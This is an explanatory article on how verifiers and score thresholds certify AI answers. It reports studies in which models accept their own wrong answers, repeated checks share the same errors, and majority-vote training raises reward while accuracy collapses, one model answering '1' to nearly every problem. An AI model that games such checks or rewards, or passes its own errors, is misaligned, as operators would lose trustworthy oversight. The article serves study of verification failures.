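In 480 runs covering all 48 combinations of eight sets and six limits, the failure rate never exceeded the limit. For each of five methods that adjust a threshold as they go or use a simple rule, it exceeded the limit in about two-thirds of the combinations. For another method, which sets its threshold once from held-out data, it never exceeded the limit, but the method accepted nothing in 26 combinations.

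Two features of the test weaken this record. The researchers began counting only after the system had accepted 500 answers, so they would have missed an early cluster of failures, which is the hospital's main worry. Each run also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order. After the first pass, the bettors were seeing verdicts on questions they had already bet on, so the record is less reassuring about a stream of new questions.

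The method can also be too cautious to be useful. With the 5% limit from the hospital example, it accepted nothing on seven of the eight question sets. On the medical exams, it accepted nothing at 10% either. Accepting nothing is right if no threshold is safe, but the operator then needs a better model or a better score.

In further tests, Khosravi and Huo retrained the model on its verified answers between batches of questions. They report no violations in 100 runs, with coverage above 50% in all five settings. In one setting, with a limit of 30%, 27.2% of accepted answers failed, compared with 28.5% of all answers, so the threshold made almost no difference. In another, with a limit of 40%, the failure rate in one run reached 57.7% even after the first 500 acceptances. The researchers didn't count this as a violation because they allowed for the theorem's margin. A fixed threshold peaked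 lower in the same test, at 44.4%, yet had violations in 12 of 20 runs, so those counts are hard to interpret.

The limit also applies to all accepted answers together. In the same test, the system accepted 88% of answers to the easiest maths problems and only 6% of answers to the hardest. Of the accepted answers to the hardest problems, 49% failed, above the overall limit of 40%. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that Selective Strong Verification has the same weakness, because its targets are averages over all questions.

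### Why use a threshold if the verifier can check everything?

The standard version of Conformal Selective Acting runs the verifier on every answer, including those it doesn't accept, to determine whether a looser threshold would be safe. But a system that already has a verdict on every answer could accept only the answers that pass. In one of Khosravi and Huo's tests, generating an answer took about 17 seconds and checking it took 59 microseconds. If such a check is available before release, a threshold on another score adds little.

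A threshold becomes useful when verdicts are delayed, partial or expensive. If verdicts arrive late, the system can accept answers using its current threshold and update the bets when they come in. For example, a company might need to accept patches during the day but run its full test suite overnight.

Sometimes the system has verdicts only on the answers it accepts. It can then continue the bets on the current threshold and stricter ones, but it can't certify a looser one. It also needs some verdicts from another source to start, because it accepts nothing until it has certified a threshold.

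If the verifier is expensive, the system can check a random share of all answers and divide each result by the probability of checking, as in Selective Strong Verification. Khosravi and Huo tested this on maths problems with a limit of 40%, using 20 runs of 2,000 answers:

| Share of answers checked | Answers before first certificate | Coverage | Runs that crossed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 |
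| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 |
| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 |

Checking a tenth of the answers made the first certificate take about ten times as long, as the theory predicts, and roughly halved coverage. The average failure rate at the end of the runs was below the limit in every row, but more runs crossed the limit at some point when the system checked fewer answers. With a language model as the verifier, checking a tenth of the answers cut the checking time from an hour and 45 minutes to about 10 minutes.

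### From the verifier's verdicts to the truth

Both methods' guarantees are relative to the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier passes a wrong answer, Selective Strong Verification treats it as correct, and Conformal Selective Acting counts it as a success for every threshold that would have accepted it. Khosravi and Huo state this limit and leave the use of language models as verifiers an open problem.

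Every wrong answer among those accepted either fails the verifier or passes it. This gives a simple bound:

$$\text{true error among accepted} \;\le\; \text{share that fail} + \text{share that are wrong but pass},$$

with both shares measured among accepted answers. Suppose the system accepts 100 answers, of which 5 fail the verifier and 8 are wrong but pass. At most 13 are wrong, so the true error is at most 13%, although the verifier measures 5%. Some of the 5 failures may be correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected. If all of them are, only 8 answers are wrong, so the true error is between 8% and 13%.

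The 8% is a share of all accepted answers, whereas the verifier's false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If 13 of the 100 accepted answers are wrong and 8 of those pass, the false-accept rate on these answers is about 62%. The rate could be much lower across all the system's answers, because those include many obvious mistakes that the score threshold removes. An operator who measured the verifier's error rates on a general sample could therefore underestimate its false-accept rate on the answers that the system accepts.

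Selective Strong Verification needs a similar correction. Suppose the costly check never fails a correct answer but would pass 30 of 100 wrong ones. With a target of 10%, the method is designed to accept at most 7 of the 70 answers the check would fail, but it may accept all 30 wrong answers the check would pass. The true false-accept rate could then be 37%.

Verifier errors can make the system too strict or too lenient, depending on whether the verifier more often fails correct answers or passes wrong ones. Khosravi and Huo reversed up to 20% of verdicts at random in a simulation with a failure limit of 30%. The average failure rate among accepted answers rose only from 19.1% to 21.7%, while coverage fell from 59.8% to 35.0%. Random reversals are a mild test, however. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong and a fifth of verdicts are reversed, the verifier reports 26% failures because it fails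 many correct answers, and the system becomes stricter than necessary. If the verifier's only mistake is to pass a fifth of the wrong answers, it reports 8% failures, and the system becomes too lenient.

*Audit-First VAPO* (2026) compares patterns of verifier error in a related method that decides which updates to accept while training a model. The error among accepted updates was 6.5% when the verifier mostly rejected correct answers, 7.4% when it mostly passed wrong ones and 7.9% when its errors were correlated. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) study feedback in which verdicts may be reversed in any pattern. They find that these reversals can severely weaken the guarantees of online threshold methods, and they reduce the damage by filtering out suspect feedback or compensating for it.

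Neither method can measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong but pass the verifier. An operator has to estimate that share by having someone check a sample of the accepted answers, and the checker may also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes bias the result in the same way as a verifier's. If a checker passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 60% of the answers are correct, the checker will pass 65% of them.

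## Why do verifiers pass the mistakes of their own model?

A model is especially likely to pass wrong answers when it checks its own work. Whatever made a wrong answer look right when the model wrote it can make it look right again during the check.

Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. Anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But to check which lung a shadow is in, a model has to read the X-ray just as it would to answer the question.

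### Self-verification on medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small vision-language models (at most about 8 billion parameters) on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh session, saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared these verdicts with reference answers that the verifiers never saw.

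On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. The paper's other figures imply that they accepted about 81% of the correct ones. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.15, compared with 3 for the verifier in the earlier examples.

Some verifiers accepted almost anything. In one test, Jin and colleagues asked Phi-4-Multimodal to judge two different answers to each of 255 questions, one answer at a time. It accepted both answers to 187 of the questions, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

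The 71% figure probably doesn't apply to other kinds of question. In tests of five models, false-accept rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical ones. Larger models may also do better.

However, high false-accept rates do occur elsewhere. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B and then asked it to verify its answers. It accepted 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its correct ones. Since 75.5% of the answers were correct, keeping only the accepted answers would lower the error rate from 24.5% to about 18%.

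### Own errors and other models' errors

A lenient verifier accepts many wrong answers whichever model wrote them, so these rates don't show that models favour their own mistakes. To test whether they do, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had each model judge all of them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The prompt didn't identify the model that had written the answer.

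They then fitted a logistic regression, which splits the log-odds of acceptance into parts:

$$\text{log-odds of accepting} = \text{verifier} + \text{author} + \text{dataset} + \text{own-error effect}.$$

The verifier term measures how lenient each verifier is in general. The author term measures how readily verifiers overall accept each model's errors. The own-error effect applies only when the verifier and the author are the same model. The regression also accounts for differences between individual questions and answers.

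All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 (Lingshu-7B) and 8.53 (MedGemma-1.5-4B) times as high. At the low end of this range, a verifier that accepts half of a set of errors from other models would accept about 70% of comparable errors of its own. At the high end, it would accept about 90%.

Verifiers pass their own model's mistakes partly because they favor that model's answers in general, right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, verifiers accepted their own model's wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The preference was about 7 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval: 2 to 12 points), but this difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 points for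 Phi-4.

### Authorship or plausibility?

A model may pass its own mistakes because they all come from questions it got wrong. Other models' mistakes include some on questions it can answer, and it can reject those because it has the right answer. This explanation is simpler than supposing that models recognise their own work and go easy on it. The regression only partly controls for this difference in questions, and Jin and colleagues leave the cause open.

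Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that plausibility matters a great deal. They had GPT-4o write three wrong answers of decreasing plausibility to each of 1,929 trivia questions, then asked Gemma 3 27B to judge these alongside its own answers. The prompt described every answer, including Gemma's own, as a candidate's answer.

| Wrong answer | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible, from GPT-4o | 31% |
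| On topic but clearly wrong, from GPT-4o | 11% |
| Unrelated to the question, from GPT-4o | 2% |

GPT-4o wrote all the answers in the last three rows, so authorship can't explain the fall from 31% to 2%. It may not explain the gap between 59% and 31% either. Gemma could answer most of the questions for which GPT-4o wrote wrong answers. When it replaced one of those answers with its own, the new answer was correct 83% to 89% of the time. Gemma's own wrong answers came only from questions it had failed. They were also the answers it had found most likely, so they were probably more plausible to Gemma than anything GPT-4o invented.

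Authorship may still matter in some settings. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. An operator can remove this kind of bias by hiding who wrote the answer and starting a fresh session. Jin and colleagues did both and still found a large own-error effect. Hiding the author doesn't help if the model checks the answer with the same misconception it had when writing it.

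### Similar models and stronger models

If shared misconceptions are the main cause, a verifier should also miss more errors from other models that resemble it. Lu and colleagues tested this by comparing the written solutions of each pair among 12 models. A model accepted more of another model's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar, both within and between model families. This is only a correlation, and similarity may partly reflect how capable the two models are.

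Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* found this for nearly all of its 15 verifiers, in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A better verifier doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When the answers came from strong models, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

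The same study suggests that shared mistakes get through because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the two answers. When a verifier rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, 39% of the cases involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier using this method will also accept a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

Training models to reason better can make them worse at catching their own errors. Lu and colleagues compared two families of Qwen models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems and were more useful for checking other families' answers, but they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

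Verifiers may pass their own model's mistakes because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families. An error in a finished answer has often survived one check by the same model, so a second check is less likely to catch it.

Verifiers aren't always worst at catching their own model's errors. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. As verifiers, Gemini and GPT-5 both did worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find.

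Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. A verifier that passed every step would be right only about the correct steps, so these models must have caught some of their own errors. Weaker verifiers in the same study passed nearly every step.

The type of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with maths and logic than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving the puzzle, whereas checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

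### Looking again and solving again

Having the model solve the problem again without seeing the proposed answer prevents that answer from influencing the verifier, but it often fails to expose the error. Jin and colleagues tried this on questions the models had got wrong. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. When the researchers scored the new answers separately, only about 8% were correct.

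They also tested whether the verifiers were ignoring the images by replacing each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and asking for a new verdict. The verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. The images did affect the verdicts, but replacing them reversed wrong acceptances only slightly more often than correct ones. Marking the relevant part of the image didn't reliably help either.

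False acceptances do more damage when a system uses them as feedback. In another experiment, each model received the verifier's verdict and explanation and could revise its answer for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The experiment didn't change the models themselves, but training on accepted errors could make those errors permanent.

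### A check that the answer can fail

Jin and colleagues argue that a verifier should test a specific visual fact on which the answer depends. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks each answer that the ordinary verifier has accepted. It uses the same model throughout, but each step sees only part of the information:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. This produces a rival answer.
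2. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which lung contains the shadow.
3. In a fresh session, the model sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It records what it observes.
4. The model sees the observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

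The rival answer helps define the test but doesn't count as a vote. This matters because a second vote from the same model often repeats the first mistake.

MirageCheck lowered the average false-accept rate from 71% to between 40% and 45%. The range reflects two tables in the paper whose averages don't agree. The method also rejected more correct answers, raising the false-reject rate from about 19% to between 35% and 38%. A pass multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.4 to 1.6, up from 1.15. If 41% of answers are correct, as in the five-round experiment, the error rate among accepted answers would fall from about 55% to about 49%.

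The improvement came from more than accepting fewer answers. On one dataset, the researchers withdrew as many acceptances as MirageCheck had, but at random. They compared balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, on which guessing scores 50%. Random withdrawal lowered it from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. But on MedXpert-QA, the dataset with the lowest scores under ordinary verification, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers than ordinary verification but had slightly lower balanced accuracy.

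In the five-round experiment, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3% and prevented the decline that ordinary verification had caused, but the models still corrected few errors. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. MedGemma was an exception, with more false acceptances on three of the five datasets.

The method also needs about nine model calls per answer. To test whether the extra calls alone explained the gain, the researchers compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary checks. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%. This is weak evidence, because they ran the checks at temperature zero, which makes a model's output almost the same every time.

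Small models may also be unable to use good evidence when they have it. In another test, Jin and colleagues asked five of the models to verify where a region was in an image, such as in the left or right half. With no help, the models were correct 48% of the time. Giving them the coordinate that settled the question raised this to only 57%.

### Why more checks of the same kind help so little

Many systems accept an answer only if it passes several checks in a row. Han calls these checks gates and works out how much each one adds when their errors are correlated. The basic version of the theory assumes that correct answers always pass.

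Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a given wrong answer passes one gate. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so $\alpha$ varies from answer to answer. The chance that a particular wrong answer passes $k$ gates is $\alpha^k$. The average of this over all wrong answers, $m_k = \mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$, is the share of wrong answers that pass all $k$ gates. If $p$ is the share of answers that are correct before any checks, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

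$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m_k}.$$

If every wrong answer had the same $\alpha$ of 30%, each gate would remove 70% of the errors that reached it, so two gates would let through 9% of wrong answers and three would let through 2.7%.

Now suppose that 750 of 1,000 wrong answers have a 10% chance of passing each gate and the other 250 have a 90% chance. The average is still 30%, so the first gate passes about 300 errors, but about 225 of them come from the group with a 90% chance. The second gate passes about 210 of the 300, and the third about 183 of the 210. Each gate removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, so those that reach the next gate are harder to catch on average.

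Han measures this effect by the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

$$\rho = \frac{m_2 - m_1^2}{m_1(1-m_1)}.$$

The correlation is 0 if all wrong answers are equally convincing, and 1 if each wrong answer either always passes or never does. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct when half of all answers are correct and each gate accepts 30% of wrong answers. For the last column, Han assumes that $\alpha$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

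| Gates | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With ten gates, an operator who assumed the gates' errors were independent would expect about 6 errors per million accepted answers, but the actual number would be about 18,000. The expected and actual numbers are the same for a single gate, so measuring one gate's error rate can't reveal the difference.

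It gets worse if the verifier never catches some errors. If a share $s$ of wrong answers always passes, then $m_k$ can't fall below $s$, and no number of gates can raise reliability above

$$r_\infty = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,s}.$$

If half of all answers are correct and a tenth of the wrong ones always pass, this ceiling is 90.9%.

Adding gates can lower reliability, because real verifiers also reject correct answers. In one of Han's examples, each gate accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but correct answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong ones that do. Reliability rises to 78.7% with five gates and then falls to 62.3% with twenty, because the later gates remove correct answers faster than they remove the remaining errors.

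All these figures are theoretical, and Han tested the methods for estimating them only on simulated data. The theory treats the gates as interchangeable, so it fits repeated checks by one model better than a mix of verifiers. An operator could measure the correlation for a real system by running the verifier twice on answers known to be wrong. If each check accepts 30% of them, the share accepted by both should be 9% with independent errors and 15.3% with a correlation of 0.3. The wrong answers must come from the system's own model, because its errors may be harder for the verifier to catch than another model's.

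The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, errors that always pass were barely distinguishable from errors that pass 97% of the time when each answer had five verdicts, but the difference was clear with 50.

There is some evidence that repeated checks help little. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one quick check, while letting the same model reason for longer in a single check helped much more. They tested voting rather than a series of gates, but as with panels of different models, extra votes add little when they share the same mistakes.

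Simple automatic checkers can have systematic errors too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites tests on reworded versions of 4,990 reference answers, in which the verifiers' remaining errors mostly involved differences in spacing and punctuation. Rerunning such a checker would produce the same errors.

### What a higher threshold cannot remove

Raising the acceptance threshold has the same limit as adding gates. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers and 700 are correct. Of the 300 wrong answers, 200 contain ordinary mistakes and get low scores. The other 100 come from misconceptions the verifier shares, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the correct answers.

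| Share of correct answers kept | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 630 | 90 | 72% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 40% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 70 | 10 | 8% | 12.5% |

All three thresholds are high enough to remove the 200 ordinary mistakes. Beyond that, a higher threshold removes correct answers and shared misconceptions at the same rate, so coverage falls while the error rate stays the same. Han's formula gives the same limit. With $p = 0.7$ and $s = 1/3$, reliability can't exceed 87.5%. If the misconceptions scored higher than most correct answers, raising the threshold would increase the error rate.

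Combining several scores from the same model may not catch many more errors. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma had stated higher confidence in the wrong answers it later accepted than in those it rejected. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore tend to remove errors that Gemma's verdict would have caught anyway.

To remove the 100 shared misconceptions, the operator needs a check that scores them lower than correct answers, such as a calculation, a search of reliable sources or a model that makes different mistakes.

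## What happens when a system learns from the answers it has accepted?

An error that passes the verifier can do further damage if the system learns from it. A system can use accepted answers to reset its threshold or train the model that writes the answers. Either use can lead to self-confirmation, in which the system's own checks accept its errors and it then counts those errors as evidence that it is right.

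### A threshold that keeps rising

Suppose a system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system is meant to refuse the lowest-scoring 20% of outputs. It sets its threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores in its memory, but it stores only the outputs it accepts.

The first threshold is 0.2. Every output the system stores after that scores between 0.2 and 1, and the 20th percentile of those scores is 0.36. The next threshold is 0.488. If the system always uses the outputs it accepted under the previous threshold, then

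$$\tau_{n+1} = \tau_n + 0.2\,(1-\tau_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_n = 1 - 0.8^n.$$

The threshold approaches 1, and coverage falls by a fifth at each update, from 80% to 64% to 51%. After ten updates it is about 11%, although the outputs are as good as at the start. The scores stored in memory don't reveal the problem, because exactly 20% of them fall below each new threshold.

Keeping the older outputs in memory slows the threshold's rise but doesn't stop it. If the system gets equal numbers of outputs before and after the first update, the second threshold is 0.28 instead of 0.36. CLOSE avoids this problem by storing refused outputs as well.

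### A threshold that looks safer than it is

A threshold can also drift too low. Suppose a system lowers its threshold as far as it can while at most 10% of accepted answers fail the verifier. The verifier passes every correct answer, but it also passes three-quarters of the wrong ones. The answers are split equally among five score bands, and the share that is wrong is 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% from the highest band to the lowest.

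| Threshold | Accepted answers that fail the verifier | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 5.4% | 21.7% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 31.3% |
| 0 | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The system settles on 0.2, where almost a third of accepted answers are wrong. With a perfect verifier it would have stayed at 0.8.

Refitting the scores to the verdicts makes the problem even harder to detect. In the middle band, 60% of answers are correct but 90% pass the verifier, so the refitted score is 0.9. The scores then match the verdicts, and an operator who compared the two would conclude the system was well calibrated.

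An operator who notices either drift can undo it by resetting the threshold. Training is harder to undo because it changes the answers themselves.

### Training on accepted answers

FixMatch and its successors train image classifiers on their own confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. If a pseudo-label is wrong, training makes the model more confident in it, so the same mistake passes the threshold more easily next time. Researchers call this confirmation bias (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2020).

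Unlike those methods, test-time reinforcement learning, which dates from 2025 and trains language models, uses no labelled examples at all. It trains a model on a set of unlabelled questions by repeating four steps:

1. The model answers a question many times, often 32 or 64.
2. The system takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
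4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Unlike the five rounds of correction on medical images, this process changes the model itself.

A wrong answer that starts out as the most common one gains share at every update. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, write out the update for a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit. If the majority answer has a share $s$ of the samples and another answer has a share $s_a$, one update changes their logits by

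$$\text{majority answer: } +\eta\,s\,(1-s), \qquad \text{other answer: } -\eta\,s_a\,s,$$

where η is the step size. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer half the time and the correct answer 37.5% of the time. With a step size of 1, which is much larger than a real one, and samples that exactly match the current shares, the first four updates look like this:

| Updates | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers | Average reward |
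|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 68.7% | 22.0% | 9.3% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 75.5% | 16.8% | 7.7% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 80.5% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 0.80 |

The average reward equals the share of samples that give the majority answer, so it rises as the model gets worse. Once every sample gives the same wrong answer, all the rewards are equal, so no response is above average and the updates stop.

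Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to match the model's most common answer, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

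### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 maths problems with majority vote as the reward. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2 that included a point for correct formatting, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem, which was the correct answer for about 2.4% of them.

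Some of the model's reasoning was still sound. In one example, it correctly calculated that two numbers added up to −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues attribute this collapse to all questions sharing the same model parameters. If "1" wins the vote on a few questions, training makes "1" slightly more likely on every question, so it wins more votes. Training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty adds up over every word that changes, so changing only the final answer, which is a few characters long, raises the reward with the smallest penalty.

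Their remedy still uses votes to set the reward, but it doesn't train the model on the words of the final answer. The model can then increase agreement only by changing its reasoning. Over a long training run, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 63.7% with this method, while ordinary majority-vote training collapsed. Giving the final answer a quarter of the usual training signal was also stable, but three-quarters led to a rapid collapse. The method still rewards reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer.

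The collapse can take longer in larger models. Ordinary majority-vote training raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.8%, but accuracy had fallen to 75.1% by the end. The new method finished at 80.3%.

Wang and colleagues describe another collapse, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME25, a set of 30 problems from a US maths competition. Almost all of the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. Agreement among the samples rose towards 100% while accuracy fell from an already low 0.8% to zero. An operator who saw only the agreement could have mistaken its rise for progress.

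### Predicting which answer will win

Training usually ends with the model giving the same answer to a given question almost every time. Hwang and colleagues show that chance events early in training can decide which answer that is. If two answers are almost equally common, either may win a vote of eight samples. Each win makes the winning answer more common, and so more likely to win again. Eventually, one answer is too far ahead for an unlucky vote to reverse its lead.

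In the simplified model with separate logits, the chance that the second most common answer overtakes the first is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{runner-up wins}) = \Pr\!\left(Y > \frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, the gap is the difference between the two logits, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. If the initial gap equals $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time. Making the steps a quarter as large halves the denominator, and the runner-up's chance falls to about 2%. Smaller steps therefore make the result follow the model's initial preference more closely, whether or not that preference is correct.

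In real networks, answers share parameters, so training that makes a third answer less likely can also lower one of the two leading answers more than the other. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. To correct for it, they measure how strongly the logits are linked before training and use that to add a shift to the initial gap. The shift can favour the runner-up.

Experiments tested the theory on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Training stopped when one letter reached 95% probability. In the runs continued for 300 steps, the answer did not later change for any of the 1,792 questions that had reached this point.

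The researchers scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, simulations run before training scored 0.144, and the corrected formula scored 0.146. The formula without spillover scored 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. These scores exclude questions on which a third answer was likely to catch up with the top two.

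The forecasts predict which answer will win, not whether it is correct. On 113 of that model's 500 questions, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right, so a win for the runner-up would have been an improvement. An operator could use the forecasts to find questions where the winner is still uncertain and use ground-truth labels on those. But the theory covers only single-letter answers, and the researchers leave long reasoning and free-form answers as open problems.

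### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training succeeds more often than these collapses suggest. In tests by Wang and colleagues with five models and six question sets, the standard version raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in 4 and collapsed in 3. The models trained on the test questions, but without seeing the correct answers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Training usually combines the signals from many questions into one update to the shared parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question. Wrong pseudo-labels matter mainly if many of them push the model in the same direction.

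Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. Four times as many questions make their total only about twice as large, while the total of signals that share a direction grows almost fourfold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong majority, $B$ the number of questions in the batch, and $R$ the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update that true labels would give. If errors and true signals are equally strong on individual questions,

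$$R^2 = \varepsilon\;\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors of different questions, and $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between their true signals. Suppose 30% of majorities are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 questions lowers $R$ from 0.22 to 0.12. If $\rho_e$ is 0.04, the same increase lowers $R$ only from 0.45 to 0.43, and no batch size can bring it below 0.42.

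They then compared updates from different rewards on the same responses by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, an alignment of 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as it would with true labels, and a negative number means it points partly in the opposite direction. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Alignment with true-label update |
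|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some reversed by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more reversed by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The second and third rows have the same error rate. Reversing labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the labels of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses changed it greatly. For majority vote, the alignment differed from 1 by no more than the margin of error on all five models tested.

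Training on votes can correct wrong majority answers on questions the model hasn't trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on separate maths problems. The majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hardest problems on which the original model's majority was wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on true labels still gave better results. Across all 500 test problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with true labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. The model trained on its own votes mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more consistently.

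These training results come from one Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the effect may be weaker for other models.

### When training helps and when it collapses

Training length explains part of the difference between these studies. Wilson and colleagues followed their model for 20 steps, while Ye and colleagues ran theirs for hundreds, and in those longer runs accuracy often rose before it collapsed. Errors on different questions were nearly unrelated at first, but a model that is starting to answer "1" to every question makes the same error each time, and those errors don't cancel. Even in the 20-step run, errors added up slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would.

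Training repeatedly on a few questions is also riskier than training on many different ones. Wang and colleagues went through the 30 AIME25 problems 240 times, in batches of 24. Each question made up about 4% of a batch, compared with 0.4% in the training run by Wilson and colleagues, and any wrong pseudo-label recurred many times.

The model also has to be right often enough at the start, although moderate starting accuracy doesn't guarantee improvement. Wang and colleagues tested majority-vote training on six question sets. The two models with the highest starting accuracy on most of the maths sets improved on all six, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of multiple-choice maths questions. Shared misconceptions are a danger at any level of accuracy because they produce errors in the same direction.

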